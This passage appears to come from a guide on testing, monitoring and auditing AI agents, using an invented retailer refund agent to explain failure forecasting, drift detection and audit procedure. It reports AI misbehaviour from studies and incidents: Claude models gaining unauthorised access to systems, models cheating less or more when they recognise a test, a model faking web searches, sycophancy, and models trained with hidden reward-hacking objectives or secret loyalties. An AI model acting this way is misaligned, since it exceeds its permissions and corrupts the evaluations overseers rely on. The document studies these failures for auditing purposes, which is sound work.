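Real failures often cluster too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, or one per 47,000. The fourth was in a transcript that the scan missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which puts the rate at one per 120 million. One partner had built all the tests involved, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Neither rate is much use as a forecast, because the risk depends mainly on how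 often someone makes that kind of error, and most of the 481 million transcripts came from other settings.

### Errors over many steps

The runs that Canale and Soulis used to test diagnoses averaged 66 steps. If each step succeeded 99 per cent of the time and errors were independent, about 51.5 per cent of 66-step runs (0.99^66) would be free of errors. For 99 per cent of runs to be free of errors, each step would have to succeed 99.985 per cent of the time.

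Testing steps separately takes as much work as testing whole runs. By the rule of three, showing that steps are this reliable takes about 20,000 steps without a failure. Running the whole task 300 times without a failure involves the same number of steps, and would establish the 99 per cent success rate directly, without assuming that steps fail independently.

That assumption is usually wrong, because some requests are harder than others at every step. Suppose half the requests never cause an error and the other half cause one at 2 per cent of steps. The average success rate per step is still 99 per cent, but 63 per cent of runs now avoid errors (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98^66). Other effects lower the success rate. An outdated policy in the context can cause errors at every later step, and a step that works in a short test may fail at the end of a long run, when earlier results fill the context.

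OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after incidents led it to pause internal use of a model designed for long tasks. It recommends that tests match real runs in length as well as content. It also built tests from the failures it observed, and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use.

### Extrapolating from near misses

The clerks recorded only whether each letter leaked an address, so a request that would cause a leak once in 10,000 attempts looks as safe as one that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) captures this difference by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts.

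They convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a straight line:

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ:

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

In the invented example below, the retailer has tested 1,000 requests and draws the line through two points instead of ten.

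| Share of requests | Their chance of a leak is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−6 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−4 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10^−1.19, or 6.5% | Forecast |

Each time the number of requests increases tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third. The retailer would almost certainly see no leaks if it ran each of the 1,000 test requests once. But the worst of a million requests would probably cause a leak about one time in 15.

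Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output from any one of 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the tested model's token probabilities without sampling any answers.

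The new method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250. Its estimates were too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. With 1,000 test prompts, the new method's average error fell to a factor of between 16 and 29.

Forecasts were better in a smaller test that was closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key ingredient or step. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 75 per cent of them correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half.

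A factor of 50 is a large error, but the forecast can still warn of a failure that no test has produced, which the rule of three can't do. The forecast has two main weaknesses. The line depends on only ten prompts, so another sample might give a noticeably different forecast. The worst prompts in a million may also be of a kind absent from the first thousand. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a larger forecast would have cost too much.

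A retailer that rents its model might struggle to use the method. A leaked address can appear in many different sentences, so the probability of one sentence would underestimate the probability of a leak. Sampling 100 answers per request is also too few to distinguish a probability of 10^−4 from zero.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee without assuming any particular shape for the tail. It puts a margin around each prediction that is wide enough to contain the truth a chosen share of the time:

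1. Clerks work out the correct amount for n past refunds.
2. The software calculates how far the agent's figure was from the correct one in each case, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest.
3. For an allowed failure rate α, it takes the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin.

With 999 refunds and α = 0.01, the margin is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 60 euros, the correct amount for the next refund has at least a 99 per cent chance of being within 60 euros of the agent's figure.

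The proof assumes only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls in the first 990 at least 99 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds even for a very poor agent, although its margin would be too wide to be useful.

The guarantee is an average over all requests, so the margin could cover 99.9 per cent of refunds for unopened goods but only 80 per cent of those for opened cameras. Very low failure rates also require many checked refunds. If α is one in a million, the clerks must have checked at least 999,999, because otherwise the required position is beyond the end of the list. If the retailer changes its refund policy, old and new cases are no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee lapses.

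### Different customers and determined ones

Every method so far assumes that the trials resemble the agent's actual use. A change in the mix of requests is enough to break this assumption. Suppose the agent leaks an address in 1 per cent of letters about opened goods and 0.01 per cent of the rest. If opened goods make up 5 per cent of returns, the overall rate is about 0.06 per cent. If they make up 20 per cent in January, it is about 0.21 per cent, although nobody has changed the agent. The retailer could have forecast this increase by measuring the two rates separately and guessing the January mix correctly, but it could not have done so for a type of product it had never sold.

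Adversaries are a worse problem because they look for requests that make the agent fail. A sentence that honest customers write once in a million letters may appear in hundreds of letters a day after someone posts it online. An attacker can also repeat a request. If it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who did not adapt their prompts to the model's answers, so their forecasts could be far too low for attackers who do.

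### Models that recognise tests

A test with realistic requests can still give misleading results if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that models often write that they are in a test and speculate about its purpose, and that they occasionally change their behaviour as a result.

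How often a model recognises a test therefore matters less than how often this recognition influences a decision. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own figures for this influence. In 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model connected awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The article objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the test results without this information.

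Two recent experiments suggest that the effect varies a great deal. The first, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

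In the other experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

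Two differences between the experiments help reconcile these findings. The line in the first experiment mentioned "agent behaviour", so it revealed something about the test's purpose as well as its existence, and the models came from different companies. In any case, an evaluator can't assume that test results are always too good, or apply one standard correction to all of them. If the refund agent's model recognises the retailer's 3,000 test requests as a test, the 0.1 per cent bound applies only to requests that it also recognises as a test.

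### Testing on past conversations

The most direct remedy is to test a new model on requests that real users have already sent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Software takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
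2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model, using fixed instructions, then counts how often each known kind occurs.
4. After the release, the same instructions produce a count for real conversations, which the researchers compare with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

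The simulated conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests were. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of the real ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts as tests in each of six groups of conventional tests.

The simulation's forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. OpenAI compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times, while the difficult prompts did so seven times.

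A much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, it was about as accurate as the simulation overall, and the simulation did better for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation did better for eight. Developers most need to know about these changes before a release, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much.

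The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real service. When they removed those differences from the comparison, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore caused less error than inaccuracies in the simulation.

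An accurate simulation of an agent must also include its tools and, like a replay, must not repeat real payments. Williams and colleagues used a language model to generate the tools' replies in about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, then used a second model to tell the simulated runs from the real ones. The second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time at first. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that date, past tool replies and read-only network access.

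Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI reports that these forecasts were worst where use has changed most since the conversations were collected, especially for technical and agentic tasks. An auditor of a refund agent would probably need the retailer's own records.

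Even a large sample of real traffic can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore still prefers purpose-built tests for rare but severe risks. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside such tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

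Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for this in the estimate. This helps only to the extent that the other conversations are known to be safe. Suppose the retailer checks 1,500 letters about opened goods, which make up 5 per cent of returns, and 1,500 about other goods. It finds 15 leaks in the first group, a rate of 1 per cent, and none in the second. The estimated rate for all letters is 0.05 × 1 per cent, or 0.05 per cent. But by the rule of three, letters about other goods could have a leak rate of up to 0.2 per cent, which would add another 0.19 per cent to the total.

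The retailer can't practically check enough letters to bring that bound down to one in a million. It would do better to have ordinary code compare every address in a letter with the customer's record and hold back the letter if any address doesn't match. The retailer could then test that code directly, including with addresses in unusual formats, and would depend much less on knowing how often the model makes the mistake.

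## Detecting when behaviour has changed

The retailer's forecasts and its 3,000 checked letters describe the agent as it was when the tests ran. Since then, the provider may have replaced the model, or kept the same weights but changed the servers, safety filters or default settings. The retailer's staff also edit prompts, tools and policy documents, and the mix of customer requests changes.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how well an audit result lasts. The study asked a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university. It did this 5,400 times, then repeated the identical prompts a year later. The model gave founders from elite universities more money both times, but their advantage shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names disappeared. If nothing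 had changed, a shift this large across the nine effects measured would have had a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring. A third run, five weeks after the second, showed no detectable change.

Replacing a model can also shift a bias from one decision to another. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about 30,000 euros more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about 9,000 euros more. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

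### Pinning versions

A customer can avoid some of these changes by pinning, which means requesting a dated version of a model instead of using its general name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek's general name `deepseek-chat` had referred to ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers in the study offered versioned names, but only five documented how to pin one, and only two published a list of the version each general name currently referred to. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the provider's published safety tests.

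Providers can change their servers while a model version stays pinned. According to Facchini, OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. Providers also retire pinned versions. OpenAI gave three months' notice before shutting down the GPT-4.1 version in the study, although its policy is to give six months for such models. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for one Gemini version to the next, and announced this in its changelog but not in the model's responses.

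The retailer should also pin what it controls, such as its prompts and policy documents, and store the model name returned with each response. Facchini's first run did not store this name, so the evidence for which model answered is the code that sent the requests.

### Running a fixed test set on a schedule

The retailer could then test its agent as follows:

1. Choose several hundred past requests with known correct refunds, and replace the payment tool with a simulated one.
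2. Run the whole set twice on the current version to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
3. Run it again every week, and before any change to the model, prompt or tools.
4. Compare the share of overpayments, refusals and escalations, and the spread of amounts, instead of comparing single answers.
5. If something differs, inspect the requests whose outcomes changed.

The second run in step 2 matters because a model can give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, the same version gave a different answer in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases when asked again.

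*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change between versions t and t + 1:

D = Pr[ g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) ]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as "answer" or "escalate". If D is 9 per cent after an update but 7 per cent between two runs of the same version, the update may have changed very little. D does not include a change in a refund from 320 to 480 euros if both count as "refund paid", so the retailer has to score the amounts separately.

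A single score can hide a change in one part of a model's behaviour. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of a model's bias halved between June and August while a related one stayed exactly the same. Changes in output format can be as disruptive as wrong answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that one Claude version wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and another wrapped its output in extra metadata. A refund agent whose output format changed in this way might correctly calculate a refund of 320 euros and still fail to pay it.

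A fixed test set cannot show that customers have changed, because its requests stay the same. *RADE* therefore recommends adding a fresh set of requests at each update. The retailer should also track the mix of live requests, such as the share that are about opened goods.

### How many runs a comparison needs

*Test Before You Deploy* also describes a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider had changed its infrastructure without notice. A single failure could equally be due to chance, so the retailer needs enough test runs to tell the two explanations apart.

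Suppose the agent used to overpay 2 per cent of refunds, and the retailer wants to notice a rise to 3 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of an alarm if the rise is real (the power). The number of runs it needs of each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

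The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution quantiles for the chosen significance level and power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small change requires a large sample.

| Old rate | New rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% | 5% | 580 |

The formula assumes independent runs. Giving both versions the same requests can reduce the number needed, because only requests on which the versions disagree help tell them apart. If the new version alone overpays 1.5 per cent of requests and the old version alone overpays 0.5 per cent, about 1,600 requests are enough to detect the difference.

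A test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. If each version overpays 2 per cent of 300 refunds, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is about ±2.2 percentage points, so the true rate could have doubled. With 3,800 refunds each, the interval is ±0.6 points, which rules out a rise of one point.

### False alarms from repeated testing

A weekly test at the 5 per cent level produces 2.6 false alarms a year on average, and there is a 93 per cent chance of at least one. Testing several outcomes each week raises both figures.

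The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 52 weekly tests, the level falls to about 0.1 per cent, and detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per cent takes about 8,350 runs of each version instead of 3,800. The Holm correction is slightly less strict, because it divides by the full number of tests only for the most significant result, and by one fewer for each result after that. In Facchini's study, the change for French names had a p-value of 0.015 in the stricter of two analyses, which would normally count as significant. The Holm correction for nine effects raised it to 0.131.

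The retailer could instead repeat the test after an alarm and act only if the second test also raises one. If nothing has changed, two independent tests at the 5 per cent level will both raise an alarm 0.25 per cent of the time, or about once in eight years of weekly testing. The chance of catching a real rise in any one week falls from 80 to 64 per cent, but a lasting rise can still be caught the following week. The second test needs new runs of the old version too, because an unlucky sample reused from the first test could trigger both alarms. Adding runs until the result becomes significant would also cause false alarms, since chance alone will often produce a significant result eventually.

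### Comparing samples of text

A program can check a refund amount, but the agent's letters have no single correct wording. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a way to test whether two sets of generated texts come from the same distribution. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, then calculates:

distance = average match within the old sample + average match within the new sample − 2 × average match between the samples

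Suppose the old version always writes "We will refund 320 euros" and the new one always writes "We will refund 480 euros". If each word is one token, two answers from the same version match at all five positions and two answers from different versions match at four, so the distance is 5 + 5 − 2 × 4 = 2. It would be zero if the versions were identical.

Answers vary, so the distance is rarely zero. To check whether it is larger than chance would produce, the software mixes the two samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original, the test reports a difference.

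With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. Gao and colleagues then used it in summer 2024 to test 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar for each set of prompts. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published.

A difference can be harmless. If a new version began every letter with "Today", each later word would move one position and the distance would rise sharply, but no customer would be worse off.

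### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x", requests one token and records the logarithms of these probabilities. Batch effects make the values fluctuate, so the method averages each token's value over several requests and compares the averages from earlier and later requests. It can detect a single step of additional training.

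*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detects changes to a model using only its output text. The method looks for short prompts at which two tokens are almost tied, so that the model gives different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then stops giving one of the answers.

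The table compares the methods on small, deliberate changes to open models. AUROC here is the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices. The last row comes from the later study, which used a different set of models and changes.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text samples (Gao and colleagues) | 0.67 | $146 |
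| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Neither new method works on every service. Only 23 per cent of the services that the earlier study could reach returned probabilities, and the later study found near-tied prompts for 78 per cent of the services it tried.

They also need protection against false alarms. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, three samples will all match a quarter of the time even when the model hasn't changed. The later study therefore combined up to five prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. It found eight changes among 53 services in 23 days. One of these changes matched a replacement listed in the host's public changelog. The earlier study raised an alarm only when its measure rose 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and found 37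 suspected changes among 189 services in just over four months. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about some of these, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

These tests show that something changed but not whether it matters. The retailer could run one every hour and, if it raises an alarm, run its full set of refund requests.

### What the providers' own checks missed

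Providers can see far more of their systems than customers can, yet they also miss changes. Three published accounts give the dates.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September |
| Anthropic: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| Anthropic: fault in choosing tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September |
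| OpenAI: sycophantic update | 24 April 2025 | From 28 April |
| Anthropic: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Anthropic: earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| Anthropic: instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first of the three faults initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to how traffic was distributed raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late August. Its evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more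 sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

An hourly test by a customer would probably have missed the first fault too. With 0.8 per cent of requests going to a wrong server, 24 test requests a day would have reached one on only about one day in six.

A 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard tests gave good results and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update because the other results were positive. Two days after the rollout finished, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI added sycophancy tests and said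 that behavioural problems could now block a launch even when the metrics look good.

**Anthropic, 2026.** *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Anthropic's coding product, none of which affected the model service that developers use directly. The first reduced the model's reasoning. Anthropic's tests had shown that this would make the model slightly less capable, but the company accepted that for the sake of speed until users objected. The second was meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour's inactivity, but then kept deleting reasoning at every turn. It passed code reviews and automated tests, two unrelated experiments helped hide it from staff, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. The third, an instruction to write less, showed no sign of harm in weeks of testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop.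 Anthropic now runs a broad set for every change to the product's system prompt and wants more of its staff to use the public version. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

A test that sends "x" to the model would have found none of the 2026 faults, because they were in the software around the model. The retailer therefore has to test its complete agent, including in long and interrupted conversations. In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed the problems before the evaluations detected them, so the retailer should also count complaints each day and keep the counts beside a dated list of every change to the agent. In August 2025, complaints jumped on the same day as the traffic change, but Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect the two.

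## Carrying out an audit

An auditor has to turn the retailer's logs, replays and list of changes into a finding that both the customer and the retailer can rely on. She should decide which rule to apply before she studies the run, or she may choose one that suits what she finds. She also has to work quickly, because evidence expires.

### The procedure

1. Write down the action in question, the rules it might have broken and the version of each rule in force that day.
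2. Secure the record. Copy the log, the documents it refers to and the settings of every component, hash the copies, and ask suppliers not to delete theirs.
3. Check the hashes and signatures, then look for missing entries by comparing the log with records that other organisations keep.
4. Reconstruct the run in order, noting which links between steps come from the record and which are inferences.
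5. For each rule, decide "comply", "violate" or "undecidable".
6. Test suspected causes by replay.
7. Report the verdict with its uncertainty and list the evidence that could change it.

Securing the record often conflicts with fixing the fault. The retailer will want to remove last year's policy from the search index as soon as it hears of the overpayment, but that would destroy the set-up the auditor needs to replay, so the retailer should copy the index first. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act restricts changes that could affect a later investigation of a serious incident.

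### The camera refund, step by step

Suppose the retailer had started recording policy versions before the 480-euro camera refund, signed its log and sent the latest hash to an outside witness every midnight. Its approval dashboard still wrote nothing to the log. The auditor starts with the retailer's four rules, which cover the price limit, the original card, the current policy and staff approval above 400 euros.

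The auditor's copy of the log matches the witness's hash and entry count. The payment company's statement confirms that 480 euros reached the card that paid for the camera. The log shows the search returning last year's policy, then the order query, the calculation, the automatic check and the payment. It shows only that the old policy was in the model's context, so she has to infer that the calculation relied on it.

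To test this, she replays the run 50 times with the old policy and 50 times with the current one, using a simulated payment tool. The agent requests 480 euros in 49 of the replays with the old policy and in one with the current policy. The old policy therefore raises the chance of this overpayment by 96 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 84 to 98. The retailer rents its model and cannot reproduce the original random draws, so the test measures an average effect and does not quite prove that the old policy caused the overpayment in the customer's own run.

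The verdict that Nian and colleagues define covers one action under one rule. The table combines the auditor's four verdicts.

| Slot | Finding | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | The agent paid 480 euros to the customer's card | Nothing |
| Context (c) | Search, order query, calculation and passed check | Any approval or refusal by staff |
| Compliance (ν) | Price rule: comply. Card rule: comply. Current-policy rule: violate | Approval rule: undecidable |
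| Responsibility (r) | The search supplied an outdated policy, and the check did not test for it | Who should have replaced the policy |
| Integrity (σ) | Signed hash chain that matches the witness's copy | Protection between the payment and midnight |

The auditor can still ask the clerks whether anyone approved the refund, or check the dashboard's database. If she finds an approval, she should report it as separate evidence and state that the signed log does not protect it.

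Undecidable cases matter even more when she audits many refunds. Suppose she checks 300 against the current-policy rule and finds that 270 comply and six violate it. She cannot decide the other 24 because they date from before the retailer recorded policy versions. The share of violations in her sample is between 2 per cent, if all 24 complied, and 10 per cent, if none did. Leaving the 24 out would give 2.2 per cent and hide most of the uncertainty. A larger sample with the same proportion of undecidable cases would not narrow this range.

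### The Auditability Card

The retailer could have found the missing approvals before any customer complained. Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure with one question for each of their five dimensions and a sixth question about lost logs. They filled in an example for Aegis, their program that intercepts tool calls. The last column shows the refund agent's answers.

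| Question | Aegis | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and decision | Model calls, searches and tool calls |
| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation | Normal steps, but not approvals |
| Which rules can a program check? | Configurable structural rules | Three of the four refund rules |
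| How far back can an auditor trace responsibility? | To the immediate executor and session, only partly beyond | To the component, but not to the person who maintains it |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain | The same, with a nightly witness |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | The payment company's statements show payments only |

Nian and colleagues want papers that call an agent safe or ready for deployment to include the card, and benchmarks to require it. Agent frameworks could fill in part of the card automatically from their settings. Marketplaces for agent skills could require information about where each skill came from.

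The operator fills in the card, so an auditor should treat it as a list of claims to test. She could run a rehearsal in which staff refuse a refund, the agent tries again and a tool fails, then check whether all three events appear in the log. The sixth question is especially useful because an operator can't answer it well by describing how the system works when nothing goes wrong.

### Recording the organisation's decisions

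The log of the camera run goes back only as far as the search index. If the retailer keeps an audit trail of the kind Ojewale and colleagues propose, the auditor can use it to find out who should have loaded the new policy. Such a trail covers a model from its training data through adaptation and deployment to monitoring, and records approvals and waivers, with the scope of each.

In one hypothetical case, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators want to know which version of the model served that customer, with which prompts and settings, who approved the release and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. These facts are often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails. Model cards, the summaries that developers publish with a model, describe it at one moment and do not show later changes.

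The other example is a health system where software drafts doctors' notes and some patients get their follow-up appointments late. In this case the investigators also need to know how often doctors accepted a draft with few changes, because a doctor's approval means little if the doctor didn't read the draft. The same would be true of approval by the retailer's clerks.

Nian and colleagues object that this trail records events in the model's lifecycle, such as the start of training and the end of a deployment, but not events in an agent's individual runs, such as a tool call or a retry. An auditor can link this trail to the run logs if both use the same version identifiers. For the camera refund, the run log would contain the identifier of the search index, and the organisation's trail would show who last approved that index and whether anyone had been responsible for updating it in January.

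An organisation's trail also crosses company boundaries more often than a run log does. The retailer can record which model it chose and why, but only the provider can record how it trained that model. Nian and colleagues list joint audits, in which each company holds only part of the evidence, as an open problem.

### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What she still cannot |
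|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the system responds to the requests she tries | What it did in past runs, or would do on requests she did not think of |
| Logs | What past runs did, and whether they followed the rules | What the software did not record |
| Weights | Whether this model could have produced a recorded answer, and what inside it affected the answer | Which training examples taught it to answer that way |
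| Training data | Whether the data contained or rewarded a behaviour | Who knew about the behaviour and accepted it |
| Internal documents | What the company tested, approved and worried about | Whether the documents are accurate, unless she can compare them with other evidence |

The usefulness of each of these kinds of access depends on what the auditor is looking for. The fault in the camera refund case was in a document, so access to the model's weights would add little to that audit. An auditor searching for a hidden aim that the model has not yet acted on would learn little from logs of past refunds.

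Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested that kind of search in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Reward models score a model's answers during training, and the researchers trained a model to seek higher scores by exploiting the reward models' supposed biases. One invented bias was that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate. The model learned about the biases from documents the researchers had written, and it also exploited biases that its training had never rewarded. Four teams who knew none of this then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

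The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model to behave in revealing ways and used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into recognisable concepts.

This result favours deep access, but only one team worked without it, and that team may have been weaker or unlucky. The experiment also cannot separate the value of access to the weights from that of access to the training data. The data contained documents describing the biases, so a good search could come close to revealing them directly. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, its training data might contain no such document.

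A larger successor, *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. The models do not reveal these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only query the model, particularly those that use other models to write varied prompts. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but several that worked well alone did not make the agent more successful. Planted behaviours were easier to detect in models that had learned them from documents than in models that had learned them from examples of the behaviour.

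So access to weights helps only an auditor who can use it, and a retailer with a limited budget should probably pay for more varied queries before negotiating for weights. Neither study reports how often an audit would falsely flag a real model that has nothing hidden in it.

### Assessing models before release

Auditing is harder at the companies that train the most capable models, because they use new models internally for some time before selling them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is too late, because a model could do serious damage inside the company before then. It adds that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and that a model may recognise a test. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, and is preparing to do such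 work itself.

On 14 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, set out its approach to assessing unreleased models. It asks companies for transcripts, checkpoints and throughput. Transcripts of internal use show what a model did when nobody was testing it. Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, can reveal when a behaviour first appeared. Throughput, the amount of work evaluators can have the model do in a given time, limits how rare a failure they can detect.

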